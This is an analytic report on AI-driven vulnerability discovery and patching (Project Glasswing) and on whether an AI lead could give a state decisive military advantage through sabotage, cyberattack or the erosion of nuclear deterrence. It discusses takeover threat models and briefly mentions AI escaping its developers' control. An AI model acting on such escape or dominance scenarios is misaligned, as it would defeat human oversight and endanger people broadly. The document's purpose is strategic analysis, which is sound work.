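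OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios reported that the company was giving only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, while the public versions have guardrails that the versions AISI tested did not.

### Found, reported and fixed

In about a month, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Some large companies fixed theirs quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser over two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). With Mythos Preview, Firefox's makers found and fixed 271 in a single version. *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* (Kumari) reports that Google had patched all 62 Chrome flaws found by another Claude model, including 13 that could let an attacker break out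 of the browser's sandbox.

Work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, has gone much more slowly. Volunteers maintain much of it, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard. The figures for 22 May are as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and those for 2 November are from Anthropic (2026).

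| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even with no new reports.

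The backlog is probably smaller than it looks. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but Anthropic sent most of its reports straight to maintainers without that check. The maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that maintainers rated only 51% of the findings high or critical, compared with 91.5% in Claude's own ratings.

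Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, has become Project Glasswing's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 more than in September. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't agree with the ledger. Its total, which Garrity had put at 421 in September, rose by 208 over the same two months. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained about Anthropic's refusal to release details. His comment on the first results, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, Glasswing gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic thought.

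Garrity counts duplicates against the project. In November, 1,670 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were marked as duplicates, up from 2 in September. Some may be flaws that Claude found twice. But if many are flaws that other people had already found, that is good news for defenders, because separate searches then tend to find the same flaws, and a defender can hope to find the one an attacker is about to use.

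### Whether the patches arrive in time

Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, well under the four to seven months that open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. However, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. If the average covers just those 75, it leaves out the slow cases, since a flaw that takes three months to patch would not yet be counted after six weeks.

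If open-weight models lagged by four to seven months from 7 April, one would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November. Defenders may have had a little longer, because Kimi K3 got only 17 steps into The Last Ones on average, compared with 22 for the first Mythos Preview. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 12% of the open-source flaws reported to them. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June had two months less to prepare than the first partners.

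Companies with their own engineers therefore seem able to patch their code within the lag, but the lag is far too short for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used an older public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, over three times as many as open-source maintainers fixed in the seven months to November.

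A patch also protects only those who have installed it. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Few organisations work that fast. A hospital, for example, may have to test a patch on its equipment before installing it.

### Attack first, defence later

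Seven years before Zero Energy, the Oxford researchers Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) predicted something like this pattern in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*. They used the example of an invasion across a border. When two armies are small, adding soldiers to both helps the invader, who can send them through unguarded stretches. Once the armies are large enough to guard the whole border, adding more helps the defender. They expected the same pattern in other contests with many weak points, including software.

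To illustrate their argument, consider a program with 100 flaws, which an attacker and a defender search independently with equally good tools. If each finds half of the flaws, the defender has already found 25 of the attacker's 50, which leaves 25 to exploit. In the second column below, the defender patches everything it finds. In the third, it patches only 12%, the share of reported flaws in open-source software that had been patched by November.

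| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws left to exploit if the defender patches all it finds | Flaws left to exploit if it patches 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

The second column rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe expected, but the third keeps rising. So the shift towards defence depends on patching vulnerabilities as well as finding them, and better models have so far sped up finding much more than patching.

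The same arithmetic shows that an attacker's lead in AI matters a lot when the defender has patched half the flaws, and very little when the defender has patched nearly all of them. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If the attacker's model finds 90% of them and the defender finds and patches 50%, the attacker has 45 to use. If the defender finds and patches 99%, an attacker who finds every flaw has one.

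The argument holds only if a program has a limited number of flaws, new code doesn't add flaws faster than defenders remove them, and the defender's investment keeps up with the attacker's. Garfinkel and Dafoe also confined the claim to growth in what both sides can already do, because they thought the effects of new kinds of attack were much harder to foresee. Zero Energy may not fit that limit, since the OpenAI models devised techniques there that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Garfinkel and Dafoe allowed that their idea might be mistaken.

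One condition may be easier to meet than it looks, because defenders can protect code without finding its flaws, by putting it out of attackers' reach. Anthropic had Claude look for unnecessarily exposed code in 25 open-source projects, including OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. Anyone on the internet could reach 4,500 lines of experimental OpenSSH code before logging in, though the feature was off by default. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that version 10.6 made about 20% of the exposed code unreachable before login. Any flaws in that part are now much harder to attack, whether or not anyone has found them.

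In a January 2026 study of four military contests, to which the political scientist Burdette contributed, RAND advises the American military to look for ways to use AI for "cyber resilience", the ability to keep working after an attacker gets in. This is sensible advice for anyone who expects their own systems to fit the third column of the table.

### Old systems and uneven defenders

The most serious objection to relying on AI defence is that many systems will never be patched. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC's annual report describes energy and other critical sectors running old equipment that was never meant to be connected to the internet. Some of it can't be patched, and the NCSC advises owners to take offline any system they can't scan, patch or monitor. An electricity company may not be able to do that without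 interrupting supply.

Defenders also vary widely in ability, and a small supplier can't pay people to watch its network all night as a large bank can. Lohn points out that state and local governments manage much of the United States' critical infrastructure, whose systems are numerous, varied and hard to defend well. A model that improves only the best defenders does little for a country if its water company still uses default passwords.

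An attacker can look for the weakest organisation and needs only one success. If 100 organisations each have a 99% chance of holding out, the chance that all of them do is 37%. Stealing a particular design from a particular company is much harder than breaking in somewhere, so this objection applies most to attacks by criminals and by states that mainly want to cause disruption.

Lohn lists that argument among nine that favour attackers. He also lists nine that favour defenders, and one of these is nearly the reverse: an attacker who gets in still has to pass every layer of defence to reach anything valuable, as in the example of the team that notices 5% of steps. He finds cyber conflict too varied for a single answer about which side AI will help. That may be right overall, but the two arguments apply to different victims. Layers protect the organisations that have them, and attackers can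 choose from the many that don't.

The first real attacks have mostly looked like that. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, and on 27 November an attack disrupted the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister said that it appeared to have involved AI tools, though the investigation was not finished. The NCSC said that the weaknesses used in the wider group of attacks were not new and that the tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary hackers lacked. The tools made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. Attackers who can get in through old weaknesses don't need the best model, so a lead in AI adds little against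 the worst-defended targets either.

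## The dispute over whether an AI lead could be decisive, to December 2026

So far, leads in AI have been useful but short. Some researchers think that once AI can do AI research, a lead of a few months could be enough to overpower every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition, which requires advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". Even the American nuclear monopoly fell well short of that.

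### How months could become decisive

The best-known recent version of the argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* (2024). Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, trace it through his writing and that of others, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It has four steps:

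- AI systems take over AI research, and progress speeds up.
- A lead of months becomes as large as a lead of years used to be.
- The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and build them in large numbers.
- It disarms its rivals before they can copy the AI or counter the weapons.

Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He expects superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND are more cautious in *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), where they treat a sudden "wonder weapon" as one of several possibilities governments should prepare for. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking.

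The argument needs all four steps to hold. Someone who gives each one a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 24% chance. A 24% chance that a rival will dominate the world would still worry any government.

The belief that an AI lead could be decisive also affects how countries behave before anyone knows whether it is true. Suppose two countries each get 3 points if neither races to build AGI and 2 points if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive lead is less likely than racers assume, so they lower the 4 to a 3. They also think two racers would take dangerous risks, so they lower the 2 to a 1. With these changes, a country that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing.

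### What a four-month lead is worth

A rival four months behind, roughly the lag Epoch AI measured in early 2026, trails by a factor of 2 if AI capability doubles every four months and by a factor of 16 if it doubles every month.

| Time capability takes to double | Leader's factor with a 4-month lag | Leader's factor with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 |
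| 2 months | 4 | 11 |
| 1 month | 16 | 128 |
| Half a month | 256 | About 16,000 |

The lag in months stays the same down each column, so measuring it can't settle the dispute. A rival could stay four months behind while the gap in capability grew enormously.

A factor of 16, however, usually describes the length of task that a model can complete, and military results don't rise in proportion to that. If a missile hits 90% of the time, cutting its misses to a sixteenth would raise its hit rate only to 99.4%. A radar with 16 times the power detects the same aircraft from only twice as far away.

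A small factor can also matter a lot if it takes the leader past a threshold. A nuclear bomb that is 95% finished doesn't explode, and a slightly better model might likewise be the first to find a way into an enemy's command network. So the size of the factor is not very informative without a specific weapon and target.

### Would the lead keep growing?

Amadori and colleagues describe a stronger belief, that once AI does the research, any gap can only widen. That doesn't follow from faster progress alone. Suppose the leader starts doubling its capability every month, and the rival does the same four months later. The leader gains a factor of 16 in the meantime. After that both double every month, so the factor stays at 16.

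The factor by which the leader is ahead keeps growing only if the rival never gets the same speed-up, or if each doubling takes less time than the last. If the leader's next doubling took two months, the one after that a month, then half a month and so on, it would complete infinitely many doublings in four months, just as the rival reached the level where the leader began. Something would stop this process before then, and the dispute is largely about how soon.

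One obstacle to a decisive lead is that research needs chips as well as ideas. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Together the copies would do the work of a million researchers, but the paper's example of what they might achieve is a tenfold speed-up, which it says would fit a decade of progress into a year. Waiting for experiments could explain why the gain would be so small relative to the workforce. If a tenth of research time is spent on experiments that can't be shortened, research can become at most ten times faster, even with instant thinking. If half is spent on them, it can become at most twice as fast.

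A tenfold speed-up would turn a four-month lead into forty months of progress at the old pace. Capability had been doubling every four months, so that would be ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even a large lead would come easily. They picture AI improving through numbered levels and suggest that, for its lead to be decisive, a country might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. If each level were one doubling, the leader would need to be five years ahead at today's pace, or about six months ahead after a tenfold speed-up, so a four-month lead would be too short in either case.

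They also expect rivals to catch up by stealing models. On a five-level scale of computer security, they put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. A rival that stole a model would match the leader's quality, but a leader with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies. The rival would also have to keep stealing, because the leader would soon have a better model.

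The leader must also stay in control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that very fast, careless progress makes this less likely, and if the AI escapes control, no country has a decisive advantage.

### From a better model to a better weapon

The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity in *Engines of Power* (2021). They argue that general technologies change armies broadly but slowly, because the benefits come through many inventions and the wider economy. They also expect the gains to go to countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. On this view, having the best model in a given month matters much less than having many firms, engineers and military units that can use a good one.

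Aschenbrenner could reply that AI, unlike electricity, might invent its own uses. But a weapon still has to be tested, built and brought into service after it is designed. If design takes two years and the rest takes six, AI that designed the weapon overnight would cut the total from eight years to six. The F-35 took nine years to get from its first flight to service, after most of the basic design work was done.

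The same delays would slow both the leader's original weapon and the rival's copy. If both take six years to go from design to service and the rival gets its AI four months later, its weapon enters service four months after the leader's. The leader would have to win the war in those four months. The rival may not need the copy, because a counter might take less time to build.

Those four months would matter more if factories were faster. If AI and robots raised production tenfold, the leader could build as much in four months as it now builds in forty, which is why robot factories are so important to Aschenbrenner's case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. China also manufactures far more goods than the United States does, so its lead in factories might offset an American lead in models.

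Three writers connected with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, take the threat of speed more seriously in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). Their example is new materials. Researchers were finding about 2,500 stable compounds a year when an AI system proposed nearly 400,000, about 160 years' worth. The three writers expect AI to do best on problems whose answers are easy to check, because a country could then try thousands of unlikely ideas. But somebody still has to make a proposed compound and then find a use for it in armour or a missile.

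As of November 2025, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They also warned that a country with such a breakthrough would try to keep it secret, so the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring.

Software is the main exception to the long timetable. A cyberattack needs no factory and can be launched within hours, although defenders can patch their systems and attackers can't be sure that an untested method will work. Disabling an enemy's computers would probably give the enemy less time to respond than any other route to a decisive advantage.

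### Attacking the leader's data centres

A rival that can't match the leader's AI could still try to wreck it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think that a country that openly bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this threat should discourage the attempt.

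The attacks they describe escalate in stages. Spies read the developers' messages. Insiders or hackers then damage training data, or make chips fail more often, so that a training run produces a disappointing model. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants come next, followed by missiles against the data centres. The last resort is a conflict that goes beyond AI.

None of this requires AI equal to the leader's. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges by interfering with their control equipment, and its makers did not need to be better than Iran at enriching uranium. Unlike the Vemork raid, an attack on a data centre could also weaken a capability the leader already has, because data centres run finished models as well as training new ones.

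A saboteur only needs to delay the leader by the length of its lead, so a raid that delayed the leader by four months would cancel a four-month lead. But if the leader retaliated and delayed its rival by six months, it would then be six months ahead, so a country that starts this kind of fight could easily end up further behind.

Protecting the data centres would be slow. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building underground takes three to five times as long. If an ordinary data centre took two years, a buried one would take six to ten, far longer than any lead measured so far. They estimate the total cost at several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach a buried computer, and adding more chips later would be very difficult.

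Critics mostly accept that sabotage is possible but doubt that it would keep the peace. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that the standoff stays stable only while countries can see and damage each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough to let foreign governments in, and any company that took its security seriously would upset this balance.

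If hacking stopped working, missiles would be the main threat left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a country might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. They also point out that few cyberattacks have had much effect, even in wars between countries that are good at them. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let companies train powerful models without huge data centres, leaving saboteurs no obvious target.

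Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Many officials would probably dismiss the danger as science fiction. But in the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war to avoid a worse position, and a government that saw its rival's AI improving very quickly might do the same. Generous and colleagues likewise expect that a gap of several months could lead to strikes on AI infrastructure.

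Sabotage therefore seems more likely to slow a leader than to stop one. That might be enough if the lead is only a few months, but each side would have to decide how much damage to risk without knowing how large the lead was.

### Could the leader escape retaliation?

Nuclear retaliation is the other response that doesn't require equally capable AI. A country with outdated models can still destroy its enemy's cities if enough of its weapons survive a first strike. A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't rule the world, and that if AGI undermines deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins.

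Hendrycks and colleagues separate two kinds of superiority. With what they call subnuclear dominance, a country could defeat its rivals' ordinary forces or cripple their infrastructure without disabling their nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly would require it to overcome the nuclear weapons too. Only the monopoly meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, but a country could still gain a great deal from subnuclear dominance, because its rivals would have to decide whether a lost navy or a blockaded island was worth a nuclear war.

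*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, contains a formula for how large a prize would have to be to justify a nuclear first strike. If π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the strike itself, the prize must be worth at least (I + (1 − π)D) / π. With D set at 1,000 and I at 10, the results are:

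| Chance that the strike disarms the enemy | Prize needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9,100 |
| 50% | 1,020 |
| 90% | 122 |
| 99% | 20 |

If a first strike's chance of success rises from 90% to 99%, the prize needed to justify it falls to a sixth of its size, so AI could be dangerous even if it only made an already good first strike slightly more reliable. Real leaders don't calculate like this, and most would be appalled by a 10% chance of losing their cities, whatever the prize.

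The same paper treats the AGI race as different from the nuclear standoff because it assumes that a country that gets AGI first and controls it would dominate its rival in every domain, leaving the rival without a second strike. The two sides disagree about whether AGI would do that. A rival that kept its submarines hidden would still have a second strike.

### Submarines

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find on submarines. Radio waves and light don't travel far through seawater, so navies mainly listen for them. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could create a "transparent ocean" by picking a submarine's faint sounds out of the background noise.

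The main difficulty is the size of the area. If a submarine could be anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, and each listening device could hear it from 10 km away, covering the area would take about 32,000 devices. Software that doubled the range would cut this to about 8,000, but somebody would still have to build them, lay them on the seabed and keep them connected, because software cannot recover a sound that never reached a sensor.

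Defenders could respond by making their submarines quieter. Halving the range at which a device can hear them would quadruple the number of devices needed and undo the software's gain. They could also cut the cables, use decoys that sound like submarines, or keep their submarines close to home, protected by their own navy, as the Soviet Union did.

The attacker would also have to destroy all the submarines at nearly the same moment, because the first explosion would warn the rest. Even with a 90% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, the attacker would probably miss at least one, and one Russian submarine can carry about 100 warheads.

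Generous and colleagues list new ways to identify underwater vehicles among the problems whose answers are easy to check. That may be true for recorded sounds. Proving that a method works against a rival's submarines is slow and expensive, because they change their behaviour and don't take part in tests.

### Mobile missiles and command systems

Mobile missiles are easier to see than submarines because they travel on roads, where satellites can photograph them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI might expose the launchers, partly because software could search far more images than people can. But a missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. By then, a launcher moving at 40 km an hour could be anywhere within 20 km of where it was spotted, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead wrecked every launcher within 3 km, the attacker would need more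 than 40 warheads to cover that area.

A launcher restricted to a few roads would be much easier to hit. An attacker with continuous tracking could also redirect its missiles in flight, or use weapons based nearby. The defender could respond with tunnels, decoys, satellite jamming, and the kind of false radio traffic that Geist and Blumenthal expect AI to generate well. AI used to hide launchers only needs to be good enough to confuse the attacker's search, so a copied open-weight model might be sufficient.

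An attacker who disabled the enemy's command system would not need to find every weapon. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility of AI that overrides an enemy's cyber defences and shuts down its command and control. This deserves more concern than the ocean sensors because software can be deployed much faster. However, the attacker can't rehearse against the real network, and a mistake would mean nuclear war.

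Low-tech precautions help. British missile submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed, and hackers cannot alter paper in a safe. Some other precautions are more dangerous. The Soviet Union built a system, known as the "dead hand", to help launch its missiles if its leaders were dead. Rendall and colleagues fear that weaker nuclear states might now hand launch decisions to AI. That would make retaliation harder to prevent but accidental war more likely.

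### Time to respond

Replacing a vulnerable deterrent takes far longer than copying an AI model. Generous and colleagues note that work on the first of the next American missile submarines, the Columbia class, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI found a weakness that only a new submarine could fix, a rival four months behind in AI could remain exposed for years.

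They recommend preparing many different means of attack, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. The United States has developed several that it chose not to deploy, and AI might suggest more. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race. Sending more submarines to sea or moving launchers out of their bases is quicker and could be done in days, but a frightened rival might mistake it for preparations to attack.

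James Fearon, a political scientist, is more confident that deterrence would survive. His essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that nuclear weapons will remain important. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear state, and that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas guessing how humans would defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't help a government decide which weapons to worry about. Any AI, however clever, would still need sensors to hear a submarine and time to deliver a warhead.

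Deterrence could weaken before any of these weapons works. After workshops with experts in AI and nuclear security, RAND (2018) warned that the conditions behind the nuclear balance might not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the mere impression that a rival can find a country's missiles might undermine deterrence. A country that expects to lose its weapons has reason to fire them early, even if the AI it fears doesn't exist.

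Sarah Kreps, in the same volume as Fearon, thinks the greatest danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that faster development could therefore make the world more stable. Faster development might shorten that period, but it would also give submarine builders and missile crews less time to adapt.
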